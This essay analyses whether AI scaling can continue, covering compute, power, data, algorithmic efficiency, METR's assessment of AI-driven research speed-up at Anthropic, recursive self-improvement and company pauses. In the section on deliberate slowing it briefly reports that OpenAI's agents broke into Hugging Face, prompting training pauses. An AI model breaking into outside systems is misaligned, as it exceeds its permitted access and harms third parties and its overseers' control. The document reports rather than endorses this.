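effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If each year training compute grows 4.5-fold and better algorithms get three times as much out of each operation, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of that growth and algorithms for 42%. Training compute is itself the product of the number of chips, the speed of each one, the fraction of that speed a run achieves and the length of the run. The formula for effective compute leaves out reinforcement learning and thinking time, which drove many of the gains after GPT-4 and compete for the same chips.

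### Compute, chips and electricity

The largest training runs already seem to be growing more slowly. If they had grown 4.5-fold a year from Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, the largest would have reached about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, the largest run by then was about the size of GPT-4.5's, which is usually assumed to be roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, it was about an eighth of the projected size.

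Companies have kept buying chips, and Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The main bottlenecks in manufacturing have been fast memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor. To expand its training runs faster than its stock of chips, a developer has to use chips that would otherwise serve customers or run experiments.

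Money may be the tighter limit. Capital spending at the four largest buyers is growing by 77% a year, and Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys about 30% more chip performance each year. Together, these increase the compute bought about 2.3-fold a year, well below 4.5-fold. AI developers' revenue has grown faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts its growth at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold so far in 2026. Revenue growth near that rate could pay for a lot more compute, though much of it would go to serving customers.

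A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about a thousand times GPT-4.5's, would need about 45 gigawatts of electricity if it ran for six months on H100 chips. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 6 × 10²¹ in that time, so the run would need roughly 32 million chips, each drawing about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI has found that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, and seven years of that would cut the requirement to about 4 gigawatts. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, had just under 1 gigawatt.

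Quadrupling that by 2030 looks technically feasible, but winning local political support may be harder. Constantin (2026) noted in the *Stanford AI100 report* that American voters had just rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

### Text and algorithms

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to run out of this text between 2026 and 2032.

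Training on 300 trillion tokens of text would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 130 times GPT-4.5's assumed compute. This assumes 20 tokens per parameter and six operations per parameter per token, so a run on D tokens takes 6D²/20 operations. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that models learn almost as much from text repeated up to four times as from fresh text. Four passes over the 300 trillion tokens would support about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The total amount of text therefore shouldn't stop the next few generations of models, although high-quality text will run out sooner than low-quality text.

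Developers can also have models write new training data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why this works well in mathematics and coding. Checking an answer is easier than finding one, so a developer can generate many problems, keep the ones whose answers check out and train the next model on them. Nobody has an equally easy way to check a legal argument or a novel. If text becomes scarce, progress on that kind of work will probably slow first, and benchmarks full of checkable questions might not show the slowdown.

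Algorithmic efficiency has no known ceiling. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year. But many improvements save much compute only in large runs. Davidson gives an example, with invented numbers, of a design that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If compute stops growing, these improvements stop becoming more valuable, so gains in algorithmic efficiency aren't independent of growth in compute.

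### If compute growth halves

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker worked out what this dependence means for METR's time horizons in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Research on algorithms needs compute for experiments, so they assumed that slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. A standard equation from growth economics shows how:

growth rate of A = k · E^λ · A^(−β)

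A is algorithmic efficiency, E is research effort and compute, and k is a constant. λ sets how much extra research helps, and β sets how much harder new improvements become to find as A rises. For A to grow at a steady rate, E^λ has to grow at the same rate as A^β. The growth rate of A is then λ/β times the growth rate of E. If research compute grows half as fast, algorithmic efficiency and the time horizon eventually grow half as fast too.

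Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026 and doubles every four months while compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Halving compute growth on the logarithmic scale would reduce it to 2.1-fold a year.

| Assumption | Doubling time | Horizon of one work-month (167 hours) | Horizon of one work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth continues | 4 months | May 2027 | August 2028 |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms unaffected | 5.6 months | November 2027 | July 2029 |
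| Compute growth halves, algorithms slow equally | 8 months | July 2028 | December 2030 |

The nearer milestone is delayed by about a year and the later one by more than two years. Whitfill and his co-authors applied their model to OpenAI's projection of its compute. In one case, they projected that a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

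The result depends on compute and time horizons having both grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Later data fit less well, because time horizons grew faster while the largest training runs fell behind. The model may still hold if total research compute, including experiments and reinforcement learning, kept growing as before. The model also assumes that AI systems will not improve algorithms fast enough to make up for scarce compute.

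### The case that returns are running out

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The 12-person panel of 2026, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, published its report on 10 November. According to Constantin, the panel credited scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but wrote that scaling was running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for frontier models cost too much. It expected the next phase to rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. It also concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way", having found no sign of AI's economic effect in macroeconomic data or companies' returns.

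Cost is a more serious concern than a shortage of text. Developers can partly work around a shortage, but they can't keep multiplying their spending if investors stop expecting a return.

Sara Hooker, a member of the panel who used to lead Cohere's research lab, had made a related argument in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She wrote that newer small models often beat much larger old ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion. Since Aya 23 did better with less than 5% of the parameters, BLOOM's size was a poor guide to its ability, and much of its capacity was wasted. Hooker concluded that the relation between compute and performance had become too unreliable to plan around, and that researchers should spend more effort on data, algorithms and how models interact with the world.

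Her examples show that better methods can outweigh size, but not that size has stopped helping, because the same methods might do even more in a larger model. To show that it has, a developer would have to train a small and a large model with the same modern methods and find little difference between them.

Toby Ord objects in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning, the method that took over after GPT-4, needs very large increases in compute. From OpenAI's published charts, he estimated that it takes twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as letting the model think longer does to bring the same gain. A gain that comes from thinking 100 times as long would therefore take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. An improvement comparable to one GPT generation would take about a million times as much.

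Companies could afford such increases in reinforcement learning at first because they started from almost nothing. A company that spends $100 million on pretraining and $100 on reinforcement learning can increase its reinforcement learning spending a millionfold and only double its total bill. The next millionfold increase would cost $100 trillion. Ord thought the industry had probably run out of cheap increases by October 2025.

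This is a good explanation of why the gains of 2024 and 2025 came so quickly, and a good reason to expect them to slow. His estimate of the exchange rate is weaker because it relies on a few charts, mostly of mathematics performance, and on the training methods of the time. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index also kept rising after he wrote. Better reinforcement learning, cheaper chips or better base models could each have postponed the slowdown, but companies haven't published enough to show which did.

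### The case that there is room

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI asked how large a training run each physical constraint would allow.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power, shared among several American sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
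| Delays in moving data between and within chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Despite the recent slowdown, growth at the historical rate would still reach that scale in time. Going from 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2026 to 2 × 10²⁹ at the end of 2030 requires about fourfold growth a year.

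The study covers what companies could build but not whether they would pay for it, so investors might reasonably accept every number in the table and still doubt that anyone will order the chips. The study doesn't contradict the AI100 panel on this point, since the panel's main worry was money.

The pretraining gains of 2026 are newer evidence for the optimists, because at Anthropic they mostly came from runs of less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI considers a run 2,000 times larger feasible, so developers who can improve models this much without larger runs can still scale up. The panel was right that smarter algorithms would matter more, but that doesn't mean larger runs would add little.

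### AI that speeds up AI research

Algorithms now account for more of the growth, so it matters a great deal whether AI can help find better ones. Anthropic let METR study this from inside the company, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and saw figures for training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and test scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

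Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them. The main measurement is a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure could mean that Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

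The estimate also depends on models the public can't use. The Indian Express lists three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. Zvi notes that the released models alone fit a single jump with Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), an earlier estimate in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, made without the newest models, was 1.7.

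METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Compute could still be essential to progress, though, and spending on experiments is a separate input. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, relays the skeptical view that Anthropic's capabilities seem to be growing because its spending on compute is growing even faster.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. If that means 80% of the added speed, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. People still direct the work, and METR found that AI can't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might.

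In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. For example, if AI speeds up 55% of the research process 12-fold and leaves the rest unchanged, perhaps because people are waiting for experiments to finish, the whole process runs about twice as fast.

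Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried a more objective measure, the amount of code merged. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this he calculated that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, under standard economic assumptions and if the code was as good and concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed. The assumption about the code is easy to doubt because AI can write more lines than a job needs.

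### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR called this reliance less than ideal. The people who saw the evidence weren't sure how to interpret it.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to distinguish a lasting improvement in research from a few lucky discoveries.

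The timing gives a further reason for caution. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position benefits if investors believe its product is improving itself. But Anthropic had played down the speed-up a few months earlier. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

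In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR also said its estimate could be too high, either because the index favours checkable tasks or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make recent progress look fast by comparison. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further very recently. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress within 12 months, but its view had changed several times during the assessment.

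### Can the loop sustain itself?

If AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more, progress could keep accelerating without more chips. People call this recursive self-improvement, though the term covers many things. Ramez Naam's list runs from AI that makes researchers more productive to a runaway loop, and he sees clear evidence only for the early stages. He refers readers to a guide by Tom Cunningham for the full range.

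The equation used for the compute slowdown also gives the condition for a runaway loop. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort E grows in proportion to efficiency A. Whether the loop runs away then depends on r = λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, and if r is below 1, each takes longer and the acceleration dies out.

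Davidson describes a common method of estimating r, dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If inputs grow 4.5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, r is 0.73. If the rumoured tenfold gains are real, r is 1.5. The first value implies that progress slows and the second that it accelerates, so the forecast depends on an efficiency figure that companies keep secret.

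Growing compute could inflate such estimates, since some algorithms look better in larger runs. Davidson thinks the distortion is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. In his invented example, a company waits a year, during which its compute triples, and measures a gain of about 3.3-fold. With constant compute, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. Correcting for this lowers r by about a quarter, for example from 1.5 to just under 1.2.

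Naam is much more sceptical. He calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple model where the loop has a fifth of the required strength, a 10% improvement leads to a further 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, for a total of 12.5%. The loop speeds up progress but doesn't sustain itself.

OpenAI's internal data support his doubts. Even on research tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. In a follow-up on agents working in parallel, Naam notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If the relationship follows a power law, each doubling of tokens went with about 7% more experiments.

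That comparison probably makes AI look less useful than it is. Chips limit how many experiments researchers can run, no matter how many tokens they have, and AI may have helped them choose better experiments. Naam himself says the data are thin. Some models of self-improvement start from the opposite assumption. Naam cites a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues in which doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

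METR's finding is hard to reconcile with Naam's range. In the same simple model, a loop at a tenth to a fifth of the required strength would raise the pace of progress by only 11% to 25%. If AI took Anthropic from 1.2 times its old pace to 2 times, the loop would be at about two-fifths of the required strength. It would then be too weak to sustain itself by a factor of 2.5, rather than 5 to 10. But the sudden arrival of good coding agents might have produced a one-time jump, in which case the pace is weak evidence of the loop's strength.

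Even above the threshold, each round of the loop takes time. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time and argues that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. If each round includes two months of training and testing, at most six rounds fit in a year, however clever the researchers are. Growth could still be faster than exponential. Lambert (2026) also took a middle position in *Lossy self-improvement*, expecting a year or more of rapid progress but no fast takeoff.

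### Deliberate slowing

Companies can also choose to slow a trend. In the summer of 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused further training of its most capable models after another incident. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These were short pauses to fix particular safety problems, and OpenAI had released a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

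Unlike earlier delays, Anthropic's latest one affects its next generation of models. The company will wait at least six weeks from 30 November before pretraining its next frontier model, so pretraining will start in mid-January 2027 or later. At 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress is 1.7 points, which is less than the uncertainty in most scores. The effect could be even smaller because Anthropic can use the time for reinforcement learning on its existing base models.

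A much longer stop looks unlikely for now. According to thezvi, Dario Amodei regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get to powerful AI first. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call for a voluntary slowdown, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Outsiders would also find it hard to verify that a company had slowed down. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees, but thezvi finds that they have only partly done so so far.

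The delay is also small compared with the acceleration that preceded it. If Anthropic stopped all capabilities work for six weeks and worked at METR's estimated pace for the rest of the year, it would still make 1.8 times its previous yearly progress.
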